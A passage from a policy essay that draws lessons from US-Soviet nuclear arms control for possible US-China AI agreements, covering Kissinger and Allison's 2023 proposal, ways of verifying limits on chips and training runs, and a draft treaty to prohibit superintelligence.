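Adding China makes parity much harder to define. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States and China combined, no set of numbers can satisfy both unless China has no weapons. Russia has also asked for limits on Britain and France, which would make parity harder still to define.

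In February, Africanews reported that American and Russian negotiators had agreed to start new talks quickly and restore contacts between their armed forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on arms control, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"), reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject. It also quoted Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, who saw no sign that the United States had exceeded the old limits.

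On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no negotiations on reductions. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had issued the same sentence in Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping to prepare the ground for the INF Treaty and START. The 2026 declaration is at most a beginning, because the first of those treaties still took two years of hard bargaining, including a summit at Reykjavik that failed over missile defence.

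#### Can we still call the treaties a success?

The treaties have a poor record of producing limits that last. The ABM Treaty was in force for 30 years, the INF Treaty for 31 and New START for 15. Only a ban on certain nuclear tests and a treaty that mostly restrains other countries remain. But for a time the treaties did succeed in getting two enemies to keep to verified limits during dangerous years, and each side learned a good deal about the other's forces.

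Lewis and Stein ask why anyone should bother with arms control treaties. The apparent restraint since February suggests that a treaty may only write down what both sides would have done anyway, but six months is too short to tell. New missiles and submarines take years to build, and without inspections each government has to guess how many stored warheads the other has loaded onto its existing missiles. Adevărul reports that the Trump administration is reviewing whether to build a larger and more varied arsenal. If both countries expand their arsenals over the next decade, the old limits will look more valuable than they do now.

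An AI treaty that lasted 15 or 30 years could be very useful if people need that time to learn how to build safe systems. It would be much less useful if the danger is permanent, because the temptation to build would remain when the treaty lapsed.

### Can AI wait for these conditions?

The conditions for arms control took about a quarter of a century to form. McNamara writes that governments took roughly 25 years to negotiate and implement a non-proliferation framework, counting from the first bombs to the NPT's entry into force in 1970. SALT I came 26 years after Baruch's speech. Over those 26 years, the two arsenals grew from a combined nine warheads to about 41,000.

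This makes the later treaties hard to copy. If Washington and Beijing have to wait until they are equally strong, feel equally vulnerable and can count each other's systems from outside, AI may have changed radically by the time they negotiate. Kissinger and Allison themselves think AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. Waiting until both sides feel vulnerable is also a strange plan, because it means letting them build the dangerous systems first.

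People often reply that a crisis can bring about a treaty sooner. The best example is the Cuban missile crisis, which was followed in under ten months by the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly sped up American policy on arms control, but it led to no agreement.

The 1963 test ban came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because diplomats had already been working on one for five years. The leaders had a draft to return to and knew exactly which part they disagreed about, and they signed only the part that needed no inspectors. Limits on missiles took another nine years. A frightening incident with AI might also produce a quick agreement on something narrow that each side can check from outside, but there is little reason to expect it to produce parity or a shared view of the danger.

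A government can also move first, without a treaty. McNamara recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step, invites the others to match it and keeps trying. Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. In 1991, Gorbachev responded to Bush's voluntary arms cuts with his own within eight days. But Kennedy could quickly reverse most of what he gave up, and Bush was dealing with a rival that was collapsing. A company or country in a close AI race would find it harder to stop first.

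If it will probably take a crisis to move governments, it makes sense to have proposals ready. Trager wants permanent international bodies that can prepare rules for new technologies before the harm occurs. As an example of what happens without them, he cites the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where after eight years governments barely managed in December 2021 to agree on ten more days of discussion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of experts that February, notes that there is still no international mechanism for governing AI. Leaders responding to an AI crisis would therefore have much less to work from than Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had five years of drafts after the Cuban missile crisis.

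## What did Kissinger and Allison argue in 2023?

Kissinger and Allison argued that the United States and China should immediately start talking about limits on AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union had about nuclear weapons. Their article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023, less than seven weeks before Kissinger died at 100. Both men knew the history well. During the SALT I talks, Kissinger had negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while Gerard Smith led the official American delegation. Allison had written a standard book on the Cuban missile crisis.

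### The argument

Kissinger and Allison begin with what they call "islands of shared interests" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each tried to win the nuclear race, but neither wanted other countries to have the bomb. Neither wanted terrorists or rogue officers to get hold of a weapon in either country, so the two governments told each other how they guarded their arsenals.

Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, set out the logic more exactly. The American and Soviet governments each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but failing that, each preferred two nuclear powers to three or four. Once both had the bomb, each was also safer if the other kept its weapons under secure control. American engineers developed "permissive action links", electronic locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without the right code, and it was then in the United States'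 interest for the Soviet Union to have something similar.

Kissinger and Allison dismiss three ambitious proposals from 2023: Elon Musk's six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "abolish AI", and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for control by a global body. They say these repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their own sovereignty. They add that no great power has ever held back from developing a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to defend them.

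Kissinger and Allison argued in 2023 that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced AI systems. They concluded that the two governments had a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines before anyone else caught up. They accepted that AI differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it, how easily others can count it and how fast it advances, but they still thought nuclear history was the best guide available.

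### What they wanted governments to do

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were both due in San Francisco that November for a summit of Pacific economies. Kissinger and Allison wanted them to hold a private conversation there. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting the danger. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise on the next round, along the lines of Track II talks. (Biden and Xi did meet, and officials from the two countries held a first session on AI risks in Geneva in 2024.)

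At home, the president and Congress would appoint a commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence services. It would propose mandatory safeguards, such as requiring companies to stress-test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Formal negotiations would come later, beginning with the countries that had advanced AI programmes, and would aim for an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

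These proposals mostly prepare for arms control. Kissinger and Allison do not name a type of system, an amount of compute or a military use that both countries would give up. Choosing one would be hard because AI has so many uses. Hatz finds that, for the same reason, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Negotiators would first have to agree on which parts of AI count as arms.

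Kissinger and Allison's proposed agency also fits poorly with their dismissal of Marcus. In April 2023 he and the researcher Anka Reuel had called in *The Economist* for an international AI agency supported by governments and companies, which is fairly close to what Kissinger and Allison recommend. They could reply that their agency would come only after the two leading powers had agreed on a framework, and that an inspectorate leaves each state in charge of its own technology. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a plan for a global body is not hopeless in itself.

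Musk's pause fits the category even less well. The open letter he signed in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The nuclear powers of the day did something comparable in November 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, though they had signed no treaty requiring it. None of them resumed for almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a large series of tests. That is a good reason to doubt that an informal pause will last, but the three governments did pause without giving up their sovereignty.

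### Kissinger's change of mind

Kissinger's early interest in AI was more philosophical than strategic. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, his biographer, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), traces his shift toward strategy. Ferguson recalls that Kissinger, in his first essay on AI in 2018, feared it might leave the achievements of the Enlightenment to "go the way of the Incas". In 2019, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kissinger warned that AI arms control might not be possible.

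*The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, explains much of the difficulty of applying arms control to AI. Software spreads easily, and a cyberweapon may stop working once the other side knows how it operates, so a government that reveals its capabilities may lose them. The three still wanted rival leaders to talk regularly about the kinds of war they did not want to fight.

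By 2023 Kissinger thought that governments had to try to limit AI. He and Allison write that two years of discussions with technology leaders had convinced them that the danger was too great to wait. Kissinger also raised AI arms control on his last foreign trip, according to Ferguson, who thinks he was right. But the article does not solve the problem that had worried him in 2019, since he and Allison still write that AI's main advances take place in people's minds and that its deployment is difficult to observe. Kissinger seems to have changed his view of what was necessary more than his view of what was likely to work, and he and Allison end by saying that it is "difficult to be optimistic".

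Kissinger wrote *Genesis* with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. It came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death, and is more pessimistic about relations between states. They suggest that the first government with superintelligence might want to stop everyone else from getting it, and might use its system to sabotage rival programmes. A rival that expected this would have a reason to hurry or to strike first. Schmidt later helped Hendrycks turn the threat of sabotage into a proposal for deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

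### What Allison has written since

Allison repeated the case for talks in October 2024, after a week of discussions among former officials and business leaders at the Aspen Strategy Group. Many people there and elsewhere thought it a "fool's errand" to discuss AI risks with China while Americans were still working out their own views. He answered that American and Soviet officials had begun talking when neither side understood nuclear technology well and each saw the other as a mortal threat.

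By 2024, however, Allison had become more doubtful about two parts of the argument. In 2023 he and Kissinger had called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant" as the similarities, but in 2024 he called them "more salient". He also dismissed proposals to nationalise the leading AI companies as "sheer fantasy" and expected that, without a major catastrophe, the US government would have no more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had with social media over the last. This undermines the 2023 plan, which relied on mandatory safeguards at home, because a president who cannot restrain American companies has little to offer Xi in exchange for Chinese restraint.

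Allison's recent comments on the wider U.S.-China rivalry are mixed. Caixin's *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (2026) reports that he warned at Davos in January of a growing risk to the international security order. At a World Economic Forum session later that year, he said he was "heartened" by the Trump-Xi summit. Xi had asked whether the two countries could overcome "Thucydides' trap", Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

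### A weapon the United States gave up

Kissinger helped bring about an exception to the claim that no great power has forgone a technology it feared in a rival's hands. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, had run the policy review that led to the decision. The United States had a working arsenal and suspected that the Soviet Union had one too, but Nixon did not wait for the Soviets to promise the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons internationally, followed in 1972.

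The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Soviet scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. So the United States gave up a weapon that its rival kept, which Kissinger and Allison say has never happened.

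Kissinger and Allison's claim would be easier to defend if it said that great powers do not give up a technology when they think it is essential to their survival and has no substitute. Nixon's advisers thought the United States could do without biological weapons because nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle, and worried that further American work on them would show poorer countries a cheap route to mass destruction.

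With this qualification, the claim probably still covers advanced AI in general, since no government has an obvious substitute for AI's economic and military benefits. But it does not cover every use of AI. A government with nuclear weapons has little need for an AI system that designs new pathogens, and could give it up for much the same reasons as in 1969.

Nixon gave another reason that bears on AI, which was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The historical pattern comes mostly from weapons that their owners could control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that besides the familiar dangers of losing the race or starting a war, an AI race adds a new one, that people could lose control of the technology altogether. A government that believed superintelligence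 would probably escape its control would not expect building it first to make the country safer. But officials would have to believe this strongly to hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

The rarity of unilateral restraint is a weak argument against proposals that would restrain a state's rivals too. *The Path to AI Arms Control* itself praises the ABM Treaty, in which both superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences that each had feared the other would build. Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide halt to large training runs, which would also have bound rivals.

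### The missing half of the Baruch story

Kissinger and Allison write that Truman sent Baruch to the UN to negotiate an agreement to carry out Acheson's plan, and that Gromyko rejected it. They leave out Baruch's changes to the plan and the dispute over when the United States would give up its bombs. Readers may therefore conclude that the plan failed only because great powers will not accept a higher authority.

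Sovereignty was certainly part of the problem, but the United States, the leading state in 1946, proposed the international authority. Including Baruch's changes in the account would not vindicate his plan, but AI negotiators could learn more from them than from the advice to avoid world government.

Henry Stimson's proposal of September 1945 is closer to what Kissinger and Allison want for AI. They mention it as the origin of Acheson's plan, but Stimson wanted the United States, with British support, to approach Moscow directly. He warned that the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. Under his proposal, the United States would offer to stop work on the bomb if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Truman went through the UN instead.

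Nobody therefore knows how Stalin would have responded to a private offer from another great power. This helps the case for direct talks with Xi, because that approach was not tried in 1946 and so did not fail. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and there is no evidence that Stimson's offer would have stopped it.

### Decades of talks and no time to talk

Kissinger and Allison take their model from agreements that governments reached over several decades, but they say AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They report that some experts think machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years, or by 2028. They want restraints in place before then.

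A defender of Kissinger and Allison can say that much of the delay in Cold War arms control came from strategists having to work out what deterrence required, why a defence could be destabilising and how satellites could replace inspectors. Today's officials can borrow those ideas. The two superpowers also reached some understandings informally, such as not interfering with each other's surveillance, and Kissinger and Allison recommend starting with conversations instead of treaties.

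But even a simple understanding can take a long time to reach. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls that this took more than a year to negotiate, although few reasonable people would disagree with it. Borrowed ideas do not remove obstacles such as Chinese officials' distrust of American proposals for reducing risk, or Russia's earlier opposition to similar wording elsewhere.

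Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules. Three of the five years have passed. There is still a case for talks, but the two governments would have to choose subjects narrow enough to settle in months.

### Are there still only two AI superpowers?

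Among countries, the answer still seems to be yes. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (roughly, "Who is the next AI superpower?") cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. By March 2026, the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 2.7%. American private investment was about 23 times as large as China's, though this leaves out much of China's state funding. Europe is far behind. Ferguson counts Mistral as the only real European AI company and found its most advanced model ranked 114th on a leaderboard.

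An agreement between the United States and China that depended on controlling chips would also need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to produce them.

Copying is a more serious problem for the two-power premise. Ferguson discusses Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programmes and "uncontrolled actors" would match it within six to eighteen months. If that is right, the United States and China may stay ahead of everyone else but control any particular capability for only a year or so.

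Ferguson wants the two governments to use their position to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, following the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Anthropic's estimate, they would have to agree before the next few generations of models came out, or keep making new agreements as each level of ability spread. The original nuclear duopoly also ended quickly, when Britain tested a bomb three years after the Soviet Union. But every new nuclear power had to build its own reactors or separation plants, while a group that obtains an open-source AI model can copy it.

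### Asking China for help while denying it chips

An early criticism came from Australia a month after the article. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing export controls aimed at China. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. China responded in July 2023 by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals chipmakers need. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that competition between the two countries has held back an international framework for AI safety.

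The best reply is that export controls did not stop the United States from negotiating with the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from the late 1940s until after the Cold War, and Moscow still signed SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had plenty of missiles, which the embargo could not take away. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind in the technology that the talks would cover, so Beijing would see a freeze as a way of making its disadvantage permanent.

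Ferguson accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China needs to discuss them now because being behind exposes it to an American attack, possibly through cyberspace. He compares the present with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

Ferguson's comparison weakens his argument, because the Soviet Union was weak and exposed in those years and Stalin responded by building a bomb. Ferguson also fears that China might respond to American superiority by taking control of the seas around Taiwan, and with them the supply of advanced chips. A weak government has reason to negotiate, but also to arm or to strike, so the stronger side has to make negotiation the most attractive option. Ferguson accepts this when he calls on the United States to restrain itself first.

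Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear race, and suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat. If they are right, China has less reason to fear a limit on superintelligence than the Soviet Union had to fear a ban on the bomb, and loud American talk of winning a race could undo that advantage.

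The two governments can agree on some things before they settle all this. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the 2024 principle on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. Neither government needs AI-designed pathogens for its own defence, and both would be in danger if a third party had them.

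## Could limits on AI be verified as missile limits were?

Governments could probably verify limits on the largest AI data centres about as well as they verified limits on missiles. Small groups of chips are much harder to find, and nobody has a reliable way to count the copies of a finished AI model. These gaps matter much more for a ban on superintelligence than for a limit on the biggest projects.

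### How the two sides checked missiles

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early study of this question, reviews how inspectors checked missile limits, nuclear test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Long-range missiles suited verification because they are large, come from a few factories and have to be stored somewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count missiles under SALT I and the ABM Treaty. From the INF Treaty onwards, each side also gave the other a list of its missiles, with their types, locations and dimensions, and accepted a quota of inspections to check the list.

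Such a list is useful even if the government that writes it plans to cheat. If Russia reported only its total number of missiles, the Americans would have to know about most Russian bases to prove the total false. If it reported a number for each base, a visit to one base could show that the number was false. Inspectors arrived at short notice and chose some of what they examined at random. Most of their work was simple. They counted, used tape measures and compared serial numbers, so that a base could not secretly swap one missile for another.

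Teams of about 30 foreign monitors lived beside three missile assembly plants but never went inside. They watched the perimeter and measured, weighed or X-rayed anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile. This eased the transparency–security trade-off, because the monitors learned what came out but little about how the plant worked.

Later treaties kept the 1972 rules against interference and concealment, which banned practices such as putting nets over mobile missiles. START I also required each side to let the other read the radio data from its missile test flights, with at most 11 exceptions a year. These data helped show how many warheads a missile could carry, which satellites could not show.

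Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind, though a violation that nobody detected would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on the sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their inspections. Hidden sites are also the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI.

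### What could inspectors count?

Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so most proposals for verification start with the chips.

#### Chips

New chips are the easiest part to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to the three companies that make the fast memory for AI chips, in addition to ASML and Taiwan's chip factories. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre, much as monitors once watched the gates of missile plants. They would need access to the factories, including those in China's growing domestic industry.

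The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a known owner may not say where its chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips.

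#### Data centres

Large data centres are the closest counterpart to missile silos. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The main sign is their cooling equipment. Smaller centres may look like any other building. Epoch AI has located sites holding 15% of the world's leading chips, but it used public sources and looked only for the largest sites, so intelligence agencies could find more.

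Inspectors can also detect large sites by their electricity use. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible from space. A government could still hide its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could hide 100,000 chips under the sea, but would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. The risk of chips being hidden in such buildings is one reason to track the chips themselves, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends.

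#### Training runs

A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. Inspectors need access to the site or its records to tell the difference.

Baker later worked with colleagues at RAND and elsewhere on how this might be done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods. Three are technical:

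- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

In one possible check, a company declares a training run and gives inspectors a record of it. The inspectors repeat part of the run on a computer that both sides trust to see whether they get the same result. They then use the sensors' power readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared runs account for only half of that work, the company has to explain the rest.

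With little preparation, governments could start using the three methods that rely on people, though success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The technical methods are less ready. Some chips already have useful security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and they want on-site inspectors until then.

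#### Model weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that anyone who has them can copy. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked online although the company had tried to limit access. An inspector who watches a missile being cut up knows there is one fewer, but watching someone delete a model doesn't rule out other copies.

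Running a model also takes much less compute than training it, so Lamberth and Scharre think controls on chips are most effective before a model is trained.

| | Visible from outside | Needs access | Methods available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Silos and launchers | Number of warheads on each missile | Satellites and inspections, both used in past treaties |
| New AI chips | Very little | Production and delivery records | Factory inspections and tracking are possible, but no international system exists |
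| Large data centres | Location and rough size | Number and type of chips | Satellites and power monitoring |
| Small groups of chips | Usually nothing | Sales records and searches | Police and intelligence work, with uncertain results |
| Training runs | Very little | Code, data and measurements from the chips | Interviews and whistleblowers; most technical methods need development |
| Model weights | Nothing | Files, though never proof that no other copies exist | No reliable count |

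### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft of November 2025 is a full treaty text with commentary. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an example of what a prohibition would involve.

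#### Its limits

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. It sets four main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

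Many existing models exceed the first limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but would need a special exemption to train another on that scale. The limit on chips would affect few individuals, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

#### Its monitoring

The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council, with a technical body to run the system. Each country would register its large groups of chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between the two thresholds, in writing and at the site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

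The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop a project, countries could sabotage it or attack it with military force.

Scher and colleagues took many of these provisions from earlier treaties:

| Earlier agreement | What they borrowed |
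|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | A precedent for starting with what others can detect, here the largest data centres |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | A promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites and sensors |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | A numerical limit on size |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Permanent monitoring of factories |
| START I (1991) | Exchanges of site locations and technical data |
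| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Inspections of suspected sites at short notice |

Challenge inspections are much weaker in the draft than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft requires its Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. This is close to the problem Baruch had with the veto in 1946. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country might then have to choose between accepting it and attacking a nuclear power.

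The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centres. Governments probably wouldn't agree otherwise, but these are also the places where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project.

#### The costs its authors admit

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI and ending the American lead. It could expose sensitive information, would hurt companies and financial markets, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think these drawbacks are smaller than the risks of a race. They say governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement. They also say it would probably work if adopted today but might not if AI methods changed.

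### How long would 16 chips need?

The largest group of chips that could stay unmonitored has the power of 16 H100s. One H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Suppose that all 16 use the 8-bit format, run day and night without breaking down, and achieve half their maximum speed:

16 × 1,980 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

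10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 731 days

The group would need two years to reach the forbidden size, the same figure Scher and colleagues give. It would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

The chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the past rate that Scher and colleagues cite, matching the capability of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model would take a third as many operations after one year and a ninth after two. The table shows how long that training would take, depending on when it starts. The figures are calculated from the draft's numbers and assume that the people running the chips know the latest methods and that these work equally well at every scale.

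| Computing power | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years | Start in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 731 days | 244 days | 81 days | 27 days |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | 39 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 days | 31 hours | 10 hours |

A cheat could even finish sooner by waiting a year for better methods, since the work would then be done about 20 months from now, compared with 24 months if it started now with today's methods.

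To preserve the original two-year delay, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when they would be looking for single chips. The draft limits computing power rather than the number of chips, so it closes the SALT I loophole for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. The threefold rate comes from years in which researchers were free to improve their methods, so an effective ban should lower it. But such a ban would be very hard to check because, as they concede, work on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

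Larger hidden groups of chips are a danger even if algorithms stop improving. Under the treaty text, governments have 120 days to find every group above the limit, but an appendix puts the time needed to find groups of between 16 and 100 H100s at up to two years. A group of 99 could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in 118 days, long before the search was over.

### Military uses of AI

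Governments might instead agree to limit what their armed forces do with AI. Lamberth and Scharre explain why such limits are difficult to verify. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a person controls, because the difference is in the software. Even if inspectors could examine the software, the owner could change it after they left, much more quickly than a country could build another missile.

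They suggest four ways round the problem, each of which works only for some uses:

- **Inspect the software.** Inspectors would need to monitor it continuously, or the makers would have to build the permitted version into the hardware. Continuous monitoring needs better technology, and an innocent update just before a war could look like a violation.
- **Limit something visible.** Governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads.
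- **Limit behaviour.** Countries could agree how unmanned ships should act near other vessels, and each could watch what the other's ships did. This would not work for AI used in nuclear command, which a rival cannot observe.
- **Limit compute.** Governments could control the chips needed for the most capable systems.

A limit on something visible would be the most like a missile treaty. But to be sure that no small armed drone used AI, armed forces would have to give up all such drones, and they may find them too useful to lose. By contrast, the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was acceptable partly because it required so little, but neither country can see whether the other is keeping it.

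### Is verification feasible?

Baker argues that verifying limits on AI is feasible because governments have already overcome similar difficulties. An AI treaty might require a country to reveal where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Companies would worry about inspectors being near their secrets, but governments accepted that risk with nuclear plants. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI training would cost at most about as much as the nuclear inspections that countries already accept.

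Verifying limits on AI depends on engineers finding affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before covering all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

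Koopmanschap and Barten are also optimistic about two of the three tasks they identify. They think inspectors could control declared data centres, if necessary by cutting the power, and could track new chips because the chip industry is concentrated. If both worked, hidden chips would become less of a problem over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years and a secret project could not easily replace them.

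The strongest reason for doubt is Koopmanschap and Barten's third task, finding chips that are already hidden. They expect this task to become impossible before the other two, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They compared eight proposals and found that most paid more attention to declared facilities than to hidden ones, which is the mistake inspectors made in Iraq. They are optimistic about the other two tasks, but they consider only what is technically possible, not whether governments or companies would allow it.

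A treaty limiting training may also not be enough. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up work on superintelligence much. Once models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would have to check what people use them for as well as which new ones they train. Scher and colleagues say this would require more intrusive controls and might become impossible.

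A ceiling on large training runs would be much easier to verify than a lasting ban on superintelligence. The United States and China could watch each other's biggest data centres and track new chips, and a few thousand hidden chips would not matter much if each side's lawful projects used hundreds of thousands. Under a ban, a few thousand might be enough to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want governments to begin tracking chips now, before there is any treaty. That is sensible for either kind of agreement, because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold without a record.

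## Which differences between AI and the bomb change the lesson?

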